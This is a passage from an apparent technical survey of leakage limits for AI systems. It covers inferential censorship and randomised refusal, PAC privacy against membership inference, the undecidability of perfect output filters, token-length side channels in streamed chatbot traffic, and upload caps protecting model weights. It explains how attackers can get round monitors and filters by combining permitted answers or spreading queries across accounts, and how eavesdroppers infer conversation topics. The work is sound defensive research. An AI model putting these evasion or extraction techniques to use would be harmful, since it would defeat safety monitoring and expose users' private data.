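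A bigger problem is that the monitors reacted to requests the agent refused. On most of the models tested, the monitors that judge actions still flagged 28–48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. One model, Gemma 4, generated all the conversations in this benchmark, and real attackers may behave differently.

### A limit on leakage instead of a list of banned outputs

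Glukhov and colleagues propose a defence called information censorship, which limits how much an attacker can learn on average. A censorship mechanism is any procedure, possibly randomized, that determines what to return in place of the model's raw answer. It achieves information censorship with limit ε if the expected impermissible leakage from one answer is at most ε for every question the attacker might ask and every prior in a stated collection.

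For a whole conversation, the paper gives a composition theorem. If the attacker fixes k questions in advance and receives answers Y₁ to Y_k, the total leakage about the answer X is supposed to satisfy

total ≤ kε + Σ over j from 2 to k of I_A(Y_j ; Y₁, …, Y_{j−1} | X)

I_A is mutual information with the sum restricted to the forbidden answers A. The second term covers anything the answers share apart from the secret, such as a random choice the chatbot stored earlier. It is zero if each answer depends only on the secret and fresh randomness. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that leakage is then additive, so ten answers leak at most ten times the limit for one.

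This is true of ordinary mutual information but not of impermissible leakage. Suppose a dangerous question has three equally likely answers, one forbidden and two harmless (B and C). One permitted question reveals whether the answer is B, and another reveals whether it is C.

A "no" to the first question has probability 2/3 and raises the probability of the forbidden answer from 1/3 to 1/2. The expected leakage is 2/3 × 1/2 × log₂ 1.5 = 0.195 bits, and the question about C leaks the same amount. The theorem therefore allows at most 0.39 bits for the two questions together. But two "no"s, which have probability 1/3, leave only the forbidden answer, so the actual leakage is 1/3 × log₂ 3 = 0.528 bits.

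The excess can be much larger. If 999 harmless answers and one forbidden answer are all equally likely, an attacker who rules out the harmless ones separately gets almost seven times the theorem's limit. Ruling out one harmless answer counts for little under the measure, but ruling out all of them reveals the forbidden one.

The error is in the last step of the proof. That step uses a sum over all answers, which can't be negative, but the theorem needs the sum over only the forbidden answers, which can be. The 2025 version has the same proof.

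A defender can repair the theorem by making ε cover every belief the attacker might reach during the conversation, as with adaptive attackers earlier. In the example, an attacker who has already ruled out B can gain 0.5 bits from the question about C, so ε rises to 0.5 bits, and the limit of 1 bit for two questions is safe but loose. Unlike the original theorem, the repaired version also covers attackers who choose later questions based on earlier answers, as the attack in the paper's experiment does.

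### Refusing at random

The paper's example of a censorship mechanism is randomised refusal. The system returns the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise returns something empty. If one unfiltered answer can leak at most L bits, then

t = ε/L

keeps the expected leakage within ε (if ε is larger than L, the system can always answer).

Suppose a question has four equally likely answers, and knowing the true one would be dangerous whichever it is. Every answer is then forbidden, so impermissible leakage equals mutual information and the additive limit holds. A reply that names the true answer leaks 2 bits. If the defender allows 0.5 bits over ten replies, each may leak 0.05 bits, and t is 0.05/2, or 1 in 40.

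Glukhov and colleagues prove that, if an empty reply is worth nothing, usefulness falls in the same proportion. Honest users would get a real answer to one question in 40, or 2.5% of the original value. The operator could spare them by applying the rule only to questions that bear on the dangerous topic, but the attack uses questions that seem unrelated to it.

The decision to refuse must also ignore the answer, or the refusals will leak information, as they did with the filter described earlier.

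### What honest users can still learn

Randomised refusal is a crude mechanism, so the paper also derives a limit for any mechanism that meets the standard. Let U be what an honest user wants to know, X the answer to the dangerous question, and Y the system's reply. Then

I(U;Y) ≤ ε + H(U|X) + (what Y reveals about harmless answers to X)

H(U|X) is the uncertainty about U that would remain for someone who already knew the dangerous answer. When every answer to X is forbidden, the last term disappears, and rearranging the result gives the previous section's lower bound on the privacy funnel.

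Suppose a warehouse stores four products, one of which gives off poisonous gas when wet, and a safety officer and a poisoner both want to know which. Because they want the same fact, H(U|X) is zero, and the officer can learn no more than the poisoner, which is 0.05 bits per answer under the budget above. If the officer instead wants to know a delivery date that is unrelated to the product and has eight equally likely values, the limit is 3.05 bits. Learning the date takes only 3 bits, so the limit does not restrict the officer.

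The abstract says that defences of this kind "inevitably incur safety-utility trade-offs". The theorem supports this only where the honest user's question overlaps with the dangerous one. The large loss of utility for everyone else comes from refusing at random.

Glukhov and colleagues note that a mechanism could be more useful if its replies made attackers confident of harmless answers, but concede that this may be difficult. Such replies are also undesirable when the forbidden answer is true, because a reply that makes the poisoner confident of the wrong product would also mislead the safety officer.

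### What a limit on the average permits

Under the ten-answer budget, an attacker who asks about the four products ten times gets at least one real reply with probability 1 − (39/40)¹⁰, or 22%. Among 1,000 such attackers, about 224 learn the answer and the rest learn nothing. The average is 0.45 bits, within the budget of 0.5, so the guarantee, like other average measures, allows complete disclosure to some people.

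The budget also works only if the defender can count one person's questions. An attacker with ten accounts can ask 100 times and would succeed with probability 92%. Brown and colleagues' monitor has the same weakness, because the provider must trace all of a person's questions to one stable identity. They acknowledge that attackers may switch accounts. Using several companies' models has a similar effect, since no company sees the others' answers.

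Someone must also specify what the attacker already believes. Fairoze and colleagues define a game for secrets in a model's context, in which the attacker knows the distribution from which the text containing the secret is drawn. A fact of chemistry has no such distribution. An attacker who has narrowed the answer to two equally likely options gains 1 bit from a full reply, while one with a million equally likely options gains 19.9 bits. To keep the average leak to 0.05 bits, the system can reply to the first attacker 1 time in 20 and to the second 1 time in 400. A defender who doesn't know which attacker is asking has to plan for the one who knows less.

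The choice of forbidden answers matters just as much. Suppose that only one of four equally likely answers is forbidden, and that it is true. A full reply raises the attacker's belief in it from 25% to 100%, a leakage of 2 bits. But the proofs use an average weighted by the attacker's initial beliefs, which give the forbidden answer a 25% chance of being true. The expected leakage is therefore only 0.5 bits, and a system limited to 0.5 bits could still answer in full every time. With a single forbidden answer, the expected leakage can never exceed 0.53 bits, so a higher limit restricts nothing. A developer who knows that the forbidden answer is true should calculate the leakage for the conversation as it would actually go, instead of using this average.

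### Policies that no program can enforce exactly

For open-ended questions, the forbidden answers form a set of texts, such as every text that contains working malware. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, by Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), shows that a program may be unable to tell which texts belong to such a set. If a language model can produce any finite text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether a text breaks it.

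Suppose a perfect filter exists. To find out whether a particular text is forbidden, someone could try every prompt and every random choice until the model produces that text, then check whether the filter blocks it. The search always ends because the model can produce any text, so this procedure is an algorithm for deciding what the policy forbids. But if the policy bans programs that would ever delete a user's files, no such algorithm exists, for the same reason that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop. Any filter that catches all the forbidden programs must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

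This is a limit on computation, whereas the leakage bounds hold regardless of what anyone can compute. Amer and colleagues stress that it also does not show how often a filter errs in practice. If outputs have a maximum length, a perfect filter exists in principle, because a finite list could record the correct decision for every text. A monitor that sees each action of a running program and can stop the program can also enforce a ban on particular actions exactly.

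Amer and colleagues do not analyse attacks that combine several permitted outputs. Even a perfect filter would therefore stop only a security adversary, not an inferential adversary who pieces together harmful knowledge from permitted answers. Randomised refusal limits what an inferential adversary learns without judging any text. But because it ignores content, it refuses safety officers as often as poisoners.

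## Adding noise to stay within a leakage budget

Randomised refusal stays within a leakage budget by withholding most answers. A defender can instead answer every question and add random noise to the answers. The answers stay more useful if the defender adds noise only to those that depend on the secret, which requires knowing how strongly each answer depends on it.

PAC privacy uses simulation to find how much noise to add, so nobody has to analyse the system's inner workings. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a phrase from learning theory.) In *PAC Privacy*, Xiao and Devadas (2022) have the defender choose a limit B on the mutual information between the secret and the output. The defender then runs the system on many possible values of the secret, measures how much the output varies, and adds enough noise to keep the leakage within B.

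The secret is usually which records a model was trained on. The operator trains the model on a random half of a pool of records, and an attacker tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in that half. This attack is called membership inference. A blind guess is right 50% of the time.

### From a budget to a cap on guessing

Let p₀ be the best success rate an attacker can have before seeing the output, and p the success rate afterwards. Xiao and Devadas prove that

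p ln(p/p₀) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−p₀)) ≤ I(secret; output) ≤ B

The left-hand side is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between success rates of p and p₀. The proof compares the same attack on the real output and on an output computed from an independent draw of the secret. In the second case the attack is a blind guess, so it succeeds with probability at most p₀. Success depends only on the secret and the output, so by the data processing inequality, the divergence between the two success rates is at most the divergence between the joint distributions of secret and output in the two cases, which is the mutual information.

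The inequality holds for any attack, regardless of computing power. If a blind guess succeeds 1% of the time, a budget of 1 nat (1.44 bits) caps the attacker's success rate at 36%. For membership inference, the cap is 84% with a budget of 1/4 nat and 56% with 1/128 nat. *SIMD-PAC-DB* (Battiston, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives 53% for 1/128 nat, which is too low. A budget above ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats puts no cap on membership inference, because ln 2 nats is enough to settle one evenly balanced yes/no fact with certainty.

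A simpler form follows from the inequality and is nearly exact for membership inference when B is small:

p − p₀ ≤ √(B/2)

### How much noise is enough

If the output is a single number, the defender adds Gaussian noise with variance

σ² = Var/(2B)

where Var is the variance of the output over the possible secrets. Noise of this size works because a Gaussian channel carries at most ½ ln(1 + Var/σ²) nats, which is never more than Var/(2σ²) = B.

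Suppose the secret determines whether the output is 0 or 1, with each equally likely, and the budget is 0.01 nats. The output's variance is 0.25, so the noise needs a variance of 12.5, or a standard deviation of 3.5. The best attacker then guesses the original output correctly 55.6% of the time, which is below the inequality's cap of 57.1%.

If the output is a list of numbers, the defender finds the independent directions in which it varies, with variances λ₁ to λ_d, and adds noise in direction i with variance

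σᵢ² = √λᵢ × (√λ₁ + … + √λ_d) / (2B)

Directions in which the output never varies get no noise. This is the main practical difference from differential privacy, the established standard, whose noise must be large enough to hide the largest change any possible record could cause.

Xiao and Devadas compare PAC privacy with a form of differential privacy by adding noise to the average of a random half of CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs. To keep the total leakage within 1 nat, PAC privacy needed noise with a typical length of 0.28, while the form of differential privacy needed 17.7, about 63 times as much.

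However, the two amounts of noise don't give the same protection. One nat is more than enough to reveal whether a particular photograph was in the chosen half, so the smaller amount of noise sets no effective limit on the leakage about any one photograph. Each photograph enters the half independently, so the leakages about single photographs add up to at most 1 nat and average at most 1/60,000 nat. But most of the total could be about one very unusual photograph. Differential privacy limits the leakage about every photograph to 1/60,000 nat.

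### Noise that follows the attacker

Zhu and colleagues apply PAC privacy to a service that classifies users' inputs. The operator makes 128 random subsets of the training data, with every record in exactly 64 of them, and trains a model on each subset. One subset, chosen at random, is the secret. For each input, the operator runs all 128 models, measures how much their answers vary, adds noise to the answer from the model trained on the secret subset, and releases the label with the highest noisy score.

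Noise calibrated to the prior, in which all 128 subsets are equally likely, fails when the attacker can adapt. Suppose the output is 1 for one subset's model and 0 for the other 127. The variance is 0.0078, so with a budget of 0.01 nats the noise has a standard deviation of 0.62. Now suppose earlier answers have left the attacker with two equally likely candidates, that subset and one other. The output before noise is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the noise is so small that the attacker picks the right subset 79% of the time. The budget should allow at most 57%.

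The operator therefore has to keep up with what the attacker could have learned. After releasing a noisy output r, the operator updates the probability of each subset s by Bayes' rule:

new probability of s ∝ old probability of s × exp(−(r − M(s))²/(2σ²))

Here M(s) is the output of the model trained on s. If the output is a list of numbers, the exponent uses the full noise covariance. An attacker who knew all 128 subsets and could train the same models would do this same calculation. The operator then uses the updated probabilities to compute the variance for the next question. In the example, the variance rises to 0.25, and the standard deviation of the noise rises from 0.62 to 3.5.

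The operator doesn't need to know how the attacker chooses questions, as long as the choice depends only on earlier answers. Recalibration keeps the leakage added by each answer within the per-answer budget b for every possible history, so by the chain rule T answers leak at most T × b. Users see only the winning label, not the noisy scores behind it, so a real attacker knows less than the calculation assumes.

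Battiston and colleagues use the same method for database queries, which roughly doubles the running time. Their system can also reshuffle the subsets before each query and give every query a new budget. Each cap then covers only one query, and the earlier objection to drawing a new secret for every answer applies.

### A million answers

Zhu and colleagues tested the service on six classification tasks, five of which are in the table below. The two right-hand columns give accuracy under a loose and an extremely tight leakage budget for each answer.

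| Task | Trained on all the data | Secret half, no noise | 2⁻⁸ nats per answer | 2⁻³² nats per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 97.4% | 95.8% | 93.5% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds) | 84.0% | 77.8% | 75.6% | 56.1% |
| AG News (4 topics) | 91.6% | 90.4% | 88.0% | 79.3% |
| IMDb (good or bad film review) | 87.1% | 85.1% | 84.5% | 69.1% |
| Census (high or low income) | 87.4% | 87.2% | 86.7% | 85.8% |

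The main result is 87.79% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a leakage budget of 2⁻³² nats per answer. After a million answers, membership guesses are correct at most 51.08% of the time. Since 2⁻³² is about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, a million answers leak at most 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ nats. Half of that is 1.16 × 10⁻⁴, and its square root is 0.0108, which puts the cap 1.08 percentage points above the 50% expected from a blind guess.

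Leakage grows in proportion to the number of answers, so the attacker's advantage grows with the square root of that number. After 10,000 answers the advantage is at most 0.11 percentage points. A service that answered a million questions a day would take about 16 months to reach a cap of 73%. The count has to include the answers given to every customer, because customers could pool them.

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changes between a budget of 2⁻¹⁶ nats (87.90%) and one of 2⁻³² (87.79%). Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the stability of the models' predictions, and the noise formula shows why stability matters. When all 128 models agree, the variance is zero and the service can give the exact label without using any of the leakage budget. When even one disagrees, the noise at 2⁻³² is thousands of times larger than the difference between two labels. The service then picks almost at random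 among the labels that at least one model proposed, and a tighter budget cannot make a random pick less accurate.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the service against an attacker who knew all 128 subsets and made the best possible guess from the answers. At 2⁻³² nats, the attacker's accuracy after a million answers was 49.85%, no better than chance. At 2⁻¹⁶, the attacker reached 64.9%; the theoretical cap there is 100%, which rules nothing out. At 2⁻¹², the attacker had identified every record's membership after 600,000 answers. However, the attacker asked about the training photographs in random order, and better-chosen questions might reveal more.

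### A student model for unlimited use

Any fixed budget eventually runs out. To avoid this, the operator can use the service to label a large set of public images and train a new model on the labels. This is the distillation described earlier as a way to copy someone else's model, except that here the owner copies its own. By the data processing inequality, the new model reveals no more about the secret half than the labels did, so the operator can publish it and let people query it without limit.

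Zhu and colleagues labelled 210,000 ImageNet pictures of the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10. Only 58.7% of the labels were right, because the pictures came from a different source and many labels were nearly random. But the operator knows how much noise went into each label and can discard any label that the noise might have changed. Zhu and colleagues used a test that lets through at most 1% of the labels that noise altered. It kept 40% of the pictures, and over 95% of their labels were right.

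The student model scored 91.86% on CIFAR-10, higher than the service that labeled its training data. The 210,000 labels leaked at most 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ nats, which limits the success rate of membership guesses to 50.49%. The method needs suitable public data, and Zhu and colleagues tried it only on CIFAR-10 because they knew of no similar collection for the other tasks.

### What differential privacy promises

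Differential privacy compares neighbouring datasets, which differ in one person's record. A system satisfies it with parameter ε if no output is more than e^ε times as likely under one dataset as under its neighbour. Most practical versions also allow a small probability δ of failure. The local version described earlier applies the same test to a single person's data.

(ε, δ)-differential privacy caps the accuracy of membership guesses at 1 − (1−δ)/(1+e^ε), which is about 73% for ε = 1 and 51% for ε = 0.04. Zhu and colleagues therefore describe their million answers as matching ε = 0.04, but the match holds only for the cap on membership guessing.

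Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* that the guarantee of differential privacy holds for every dataset, even if the attacker knows every record but one. They suggest that this may be more than practical attacks require. PAC privacy's guarantee depends much more on what the attacker knows. With 128 possible subsets, learning one person's membership rules out about half of the remaining subsets. Fourteen people who knew whether the operator had used their records could together identify the subset with 99% probability and so learn everyone else's membership, without querying the service. They would need the list of subsets, which a real operator would keep private, but the theory assumes that the attacker has it.

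A more serious gap is that PAC privacy protects only the information about which half of the pool was used for training, and assumes that the attacker already knows every record in the pool. If a hospital's pool consists of its cancer patients, patients want to hide that they are in the pool at all. A service could publish the entire pool and leak nothing by PAC privacy's measure, as long as it did not reveal which half it had trained on.

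The same gap can matter for a service that behaves sensibly. Suppose a private address appears in ten records. Each subset omits all ten with probability 1/1,024, so there is about an 88% chance that all 128 subsets contain the address. If every model has memorised it, they can all give the same answer, and the service can reveal the address without using any of the budget. A fact that appears in only one record is safer, because the 64 models trained without that record would have to produce the same answer some other way.

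How well PAC privacy protects an unusual person depends on how the operator simulates the secret. *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy* criticises methods that set the noise by an average over an assumed distribution, because the assumption can fail when the data contain outliers. For example, an operator might release the average wealth of a random half of 100 people, one of whom has a billion dollars while the rest have about $100,000 each. If the operator assumes that wealth follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $50,000, a budget of 0.01 nats calls for noise of about $50,000. That is too little to hide whether the billionaire is in the chosen half, because the average is about $20 million with the billionaire and $100,000 without.

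An operator who simulates by taking random halves of the actual pool sees that jump and adds about $71 million of noise. This protects the billionaire but makes the published average useless. Zhu and colleagues simulate this way, and their 51.08% cap holds for every record in the pool, however unusual.

Mutual information is an average, so, as described earlier, it can be small even if a system occasionally reveals a secret outright. *Quantification of privacy loss (Q)*, part of Damien Desfontaines's thesis on differential privacy, also notes this weakness. A total budget of 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ nats would let a system reveal one person's membership outright about one time in 3,000. Gaussian noise doesn't fail in this way, but the budget alone doesn't prevent such failures. The δ in differential privacy allows the same kind of failure, usually with a much smaller probability.

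In *PAC Privacy and Black Box Privatization* (2025), Xiao and Devadas accept that a guarantee for attackers with arbitrary beliefs requires comparing inputs, as differential privacy does. They defend PAC privacy by arguing that a tight worst-case analysis is often very hard. For example, no useful worst-case bound was available for a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. With a budget of 1 nat, PAC privacy's noise lowered the network's accuracy only from 94.8% to 93.5%, though that budget again puts no cap on guesses about a single record.

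*Breaking the Gaussian Barrier* (2025), by contrast, argues that existing PAC privacy methods add more noise than they need. The variance-based formula is exact only if the output follows a bell curve. For example, a yes/no output can leak at most 0.69 nats, but the formula still adds noise when the budget is 1 nat.

### Many answers under differential privacy

Under differential privacy, the values of ε for separate answers also add up, provided the answers use independent randomness. A sharper theorem gives a total that grows roughly with the square root of the number of answers when each ε is small. The cap on the accuracy of membership guesses therefore rises at a similar rate under both standards, and PAC privacy's advantage is that it needs less noise per answer.

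To show this, Zhu and colleagues built a differentially private service from models trained on separate parts of the data. The models vote on each label, and the operator adds noise to the vote count. One person's record can change one model's vote, so the noise has to hide one vote even when all the models agree. With the membership cap fixed at 73%, this service's accuracy fell to the level of random guessing as it gave more answers, while the PAC-private service levelled off at the accuracies in the table.

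Differentially private training does better. The operator adds noise at every training step and can then publish the finished model, so answering questions leaks nothing further. The best accuracy Zhu and colleagues cite for it on CIFAR-10 without public data is 72.3% at ε = 1, compared with 87.8% for their service. With public ImageNet data, differentially private training reaches 94.7% at ε = 1, while their student model reaches 91.9% with a much lower membership cap. But the differentially private models also protect people whose presence in the pool is secret.

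### PACZero

*PACZero* (Ertan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies PAC privacy to fine-tuning language models. Measuring how billions of parameters vary together would take far too much computation, so PACZero reduces each training step to one bit.

At each step, the operator picks a random direction z in the model's parameter space and measures the error on every record after a small move along z and after an equal move the other way. For each of 128 subsets of the pool, the sign of the average difference between the two errors shows which move gives the lower average error. The operator then moves the parameters in one of the two directions. Since the random directions are public, a step reveals only the choice of sign about the data.

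If all 128 subsets give the same sign, using it leaks no information. This happened on 13% to 74% of steps, depending on the model and task. On the other steps, the operator can pass the secret subset's sign through a channel noisy enough to stay within the budget. Ertan and colleagues also tested two versions with a budget of zero. When the subsets disagree, one version picks the sign by coin toss and the other uses the majority sign.

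The table shows the majority version for full fine-tuning on pools of 1,000 records. In SST-2, the model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and the score is accuracy. In SQuAD, it answers questions about a passage of text, and the score is F1, a measure of word overlap with the right answer.

| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | PACZero, zero budget | Same training method, no privacy | Differential privacy, ε = 2 |
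| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-6.7B, SST-2 | 61.2 | 91.6 | 93.6 | 92.7 |
| OPT-6.7B, SQuAD | 36.6 | 77.1 | 75.2 | 78.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SST-2 | 59.8 | 92.8 | 92.4 | 92.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SQuAD | 64.8 | 87.8 | 89.0 | 88.4 |

In all 16 combinations of model, task and training style, this version scored within 2 points of the same method without privacy. The gap can widen with more training. When Ertan and colleagues trained OPT-6.7B four times as long on SQuAD, the score was 83.6 without privacy and 79.0 with PACZero. PACZero did better than differentially private training at the latter's stricter settings. On SST-2 with the smaller OPT-1.3B, PACZero's majority version scored 90.1%, compared with 86.9% for the best differentially private run at ε = 1 or below.

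A model trained with a zero leakage budget can improve from 37 to 77 points and still leak nothing about which subset is secret, because its training never uses that choice. The majority sign comes from all 128 subsets together, so the operator could draw the secret after training and end up with the same model. Ertan and colleagues ran nine membership attacks that tried to tell the secret subset's records from the others. As expected for a model that doesn't depend on the secret, the attacks did no better than chance.

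Every record in the pool takes part in the vote, so the operator should answer "yes" to anyone who asks whether it used their data. Ertan and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call differential privacy the stronger guarantee. They leave open how much an outsider who doesn't know the pool could learn about it from the training steps. A budget of zero in PACZero is therefore no substitute for a small ε when the pool is confidential.

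### What blocks the method for open-ended text

The prediction service works because 128 models often agree on one label out of ten. They are much less likely to agree on the wording of a paragraph. If they agreed on 95% of tokens, they would agree on every token of a 100-token answer only 0.6% of the time. Whenever they disagreed and the budget was tight, the service would have to choose almost at random among the proposed tokens, and one bad choice can spoil the rest of the answer.

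Releasing the models' probabilities requires more noise than releasing a single choice, because the probabilities differ slightly from model to model even when the top choice is the same. When Zhu and colleagues added noise to the probabilities on CIFAR-10, accuracy at a leakage budget of 2⁻³² nats fell from 87.8% to 33.4%.

Text also uses up the budget faster, because every token is a separate release. A million answers of 500 tokens each, at 2⁻³² nats per token, leak up to 0.12 nats, which raises the cap on the success rate of membership guesses from 51% to 74%. The operator has to train 128 models and run all of them for every token. Zhu and colleagues leave longer sequences to future work.

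PACZero avoids these problems by protecting the training steps, so the finished model can write any amount of text without using more of the leakage budget. But it protects only the fine-tuning data, not the much larger body of text the model first learned from. Each step measures the error on every record twice, which is practical for 1,000 records but not for millions. Training on a small random sample at each step would take less computation but need a new privacy proof.

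Hidden instructions are even harder to protect with noise, because a company writes them to change its chatbot's answers. An operator could in principle list 128 plausible sets of instructions, run the model under each, and add noise wherever the answers differ, but the noise would be heaviest in the answers where the instructions matter most.

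## Limiting what a channel can carry: traffic padding and caps on outgoing data

Noise protects a secret efficiently only if the defender knows how the answers depend on the secret. A defender who doesn't know this can instead limit how much information the output channel can carry. If an attacker can distinguish only N different outputs, each output can carry at most log₂ N bits, by the counting limit given earlier. This limit applies to both capacity and min-capacity, which is the better measure for the worst case, and the defender doesn't have to predict the attack. But it covers only the channels the defender has counted, and it restricts honest traffic as much as an attacker's.

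### What an eavesdropper sees when an answer streams

Most chat services send each token as soon as the language model produces it, so that the user can start reading. Encryption hides the characters in a token but not their number. Under TLS, the standard that protects web connections, an encrypted message is usually as long as the original plus a fixed number of bytes. If the fixed part is 100 bytes, packets of 103, 107 and 102 bytes contain tokens of 3, 7 and 2 characters. The time between packets also varies, partly because some services produce several easily predicted tokens in one step.

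A 300-token answer therefore gives an internet provider, or someone on the same café network, 300 sizes and 299 gaps to study. If the service sent the whole answer at once, the eavesdropper would get one size and one delay, but the user would see nothing until the answer was finished.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how much these patterns reveal about what a user asked. They picked one sensitive subject, the legality of money laundering, and had a model write 100 phrasings of a question about it. They sent each phrasing 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. Then they trained classifiers on the packet sizes and timings, and tested them on phrasings held back from training.

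Their score is average precision. A classifier ranks conversations from most to least suspicious, and the score averages the share of correct identifications as the eavesdropper goes down the ranking. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one would score about 46% here. The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models. (The paper's text puts these 17 above 98%, but only 12 of its listed scores are that high.) The lowest score was 71%, on Amazon's Nova Lite. For most models, packet sizes alone were enough.

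An eavesdropper who monitors thousands of people also needs very few false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or project that if there were 10,000 other conversations for every one about money laundering, an eavesdropper could find up to 20% of the target conversations on 17 models with no false alarms. They acknowledge that they are extrapolating, and the projection is weak because the published figures imply that each test included only about 2,300 unrelated questions. One false alarm among those questions would have cut the projected precision from 100% to 4.5%. Even with no false alarms in 2,300 questions, the true precision could be below 2%.

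The test was also easier than recognising a subject in general. All 100 phrasings express nearly the same question, so the replies probably resembled one another more than real conversations about financial crime would.

In *NETECHO*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct whole conversations from encrypted traffic. On medical and legal applications, they recovered an average of about 70% of the information in each conversation. Of the seven common ways of deploying a chatbot they examined, only one had full defences. Companies that build on someone else's model often can't add padding themselves, because it requires changes to the streaming protocol.

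### Padding, batching and fake packets

McDonald and Bar Or measured three defences. Random padding adds text of random length to each packet, batching sends several tokens together, and packet injection mixes in fake packets at random times.

| Defence | Model tested | Average precision before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random padding | GPT-4o mini, run by Microsoft | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batches of five tokens | GPT-4o mini, run by OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% |
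| Packet injection | GPT-4o mini, run by OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Batching usually worked better than the table suggests. McDonald and Bar Or chose GPT-4o mini for this comparison because the defences were less effective on it, which they could not explain. On most of the other models they tried, batches of five tokens removed most of the risk. But Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models already sent about 4.4 tokens per packet, and the classifiers still scored 99% on them. Packet injection keeps the stream fast but typically doubles or triples the traffic.

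Random padding is weak because an eavesdropper can average it out, just as repeated noisy answers eventually reveal a secret bit. Suppose each token gets a random 0 to 15 extra characters. This makes the length of one token uncertain by about 4.6 characters, but over 400 tokens the eavesdropper can still estimate the average length to within about 0.23 characters. The padding also doesn't hide the number of packets or their timing.

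By November 2025, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had deployed fixes, and the scores for the 28 models date from before then. McDonald and Bar Or think the kind of padding they tested probably makes the attack impractical for now, although they found that the classifiers kept improving with more training data.

### Whether efficient traffic has to leak

Liu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic*, argue that no system can be efficient and leak nothing. Their proof compares two activities, say watching a video and sending a message, by some feature of the traffic such as the number of bytes in the first ten seconds. It uses four quantities:

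- Δ is the difference between the feature's average values for the two activities, before encryption.
- C is the most by which encryption and the network alter the traffic, on average.
- L is the most by which the feature can change for each unit of alteration.
- ρ is the share of the remaining difference that the eavesdropper's measurements preserve.

Alteration can move each average by at most LC, so a difference of at least Δ − 2LC survives the journey, and the eavesdropper measures at least ρ(Δ − 2LC). If the measurement runs from −1 to 1 and the two activities are equally likely, the best guess is right with probability at least

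1/2 + ρ(Δ − 2LC)/4

and the leakage is at least

I(X;Y) ≥ (1/(2 ln 2)) × (ρ(Δ − 2LC)/2)²

In Liu and colleagues' example, ρ is 0.8, Δ is 1 and LC is 0.2. The eavesdropper then guesses correctly at least 62% of the time, and the traffic leaks at least 0.042 bits.

The proof requires C to be less than Δ/(2L), meaning that changes to the traffic are too small to erase the difference between the two activities. Leakage is certain under that assumption, but the result depends almost entirely on it. Liu and colleagues justify the assumption by arguing that heavy padding and long delays are inefficient. But efficiency only makes C small in absolute terms, and the proof requires it to be small compared with the difference that the defender wants to hide.

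Hiding a small difference can take little extra traffic. Suppose one kind of question always gets an answer of 400 equal packets and another kind always gets 410, at the same steady rate. Adding ten empty packets to each shorter answer increases its traffic by 2.5% and makes the two kinds indistinguishable. Leakage is then zero, and the system is still efficient. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only alterations of fewer than 5 packets, but it disproves the paper's broader claim that efficient systems can't achieve zero leakage. The paper's argument does support the narrower conclusion that hiding a large difference requires altering the traffic a lot.

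The leakage from n independent observations is at most n times the leakage from one, though Liu and colleagues state that it is exactly n times. If it were exact, 100 observations at 0.042 bits each would leak 4.2 bits about a one-bit secret, which is impossible.

### What constant traffic would cost

The surest way to hide sizes and timing is to send packets of one size at a constant rate, using filler when there is no data to send. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) puts the bandwidth overhead of BuFLO, one such scheme for web browsing, at over 100%. In a test cited by Liu and colleagues, another scheme, Tamaraw, increased bandwidth use by 135% and delays by 78% on the anonymity network Tor.

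Web pages are large and vary greatly in size, while chat answers are mostly short text, so padding calculations for web pages don't carry over to chat. Suppose a service sends one 200-byte packet every 20 milliseconds, allows answers of up to 4,096 tokens, and runs a model fast enough to fill every packet until the answer ends. An eavesdropper can then learn only how many packets the answer took.

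| When the stream stops | Possible lengths | Most that one answer can leak | Packets for a 300-token answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When the answer ends | 4,096 | 12 bits | 300 |
| At the next of 64, 128, 256, … 4,096 | 7 | 2.8 bits | 512 |
| Always after 4,096 packets | 1 | 0 bits | 4,096 |

The last option sends almost 14 times as much data as the first, but the total is only 0.8 megabytes, and the model doesn't have to generate the filler. The bigger problem is that the stream lasts 82 seconds. If a user reads the answer in 20 seconds and sends another question, an observer can tell that the answer was short. To prevent this, the app would have to hold the question back for a minute. Stopping at the next power of two is far less disruptive, but it could leak 2.8 bits per answer, or 56 bits over 20 answers.

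*Structural Decomposability* describes a defence that uses less bandwidth. It defeated seven known attacks 97% of the time with less than 2% extra bandwidth. The paper also reports that earlier defences failed once attackers used traffic features that the designers had not changed. For example, attacks based on packet sizes and directions defeated a scheme that added random delays. A limit based on counting possible streams avoids this weakness because it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. NetShaper, a 2024 system, falls between these two approaches. It adds noise to the traffic under a differential privacy guarantee, and the operator can choose how to balance bandwidth use against protection.

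### Capping the data that leaves a building

A company that keeps a model's weights on its servers can limit how much data leaves them. In its simplest form, an upload cap is a counter at the edge of the network that adds up outgoing bytes and, when the total passes a threshold, slows or stops the transfer and alerts staff. It doesn't need to recognise stolen data, so disguising the data doesn't help an intruder get more of it through. Under a cap of one gigabyte a day, a terabyte of weights would take 1,000 days to leave.

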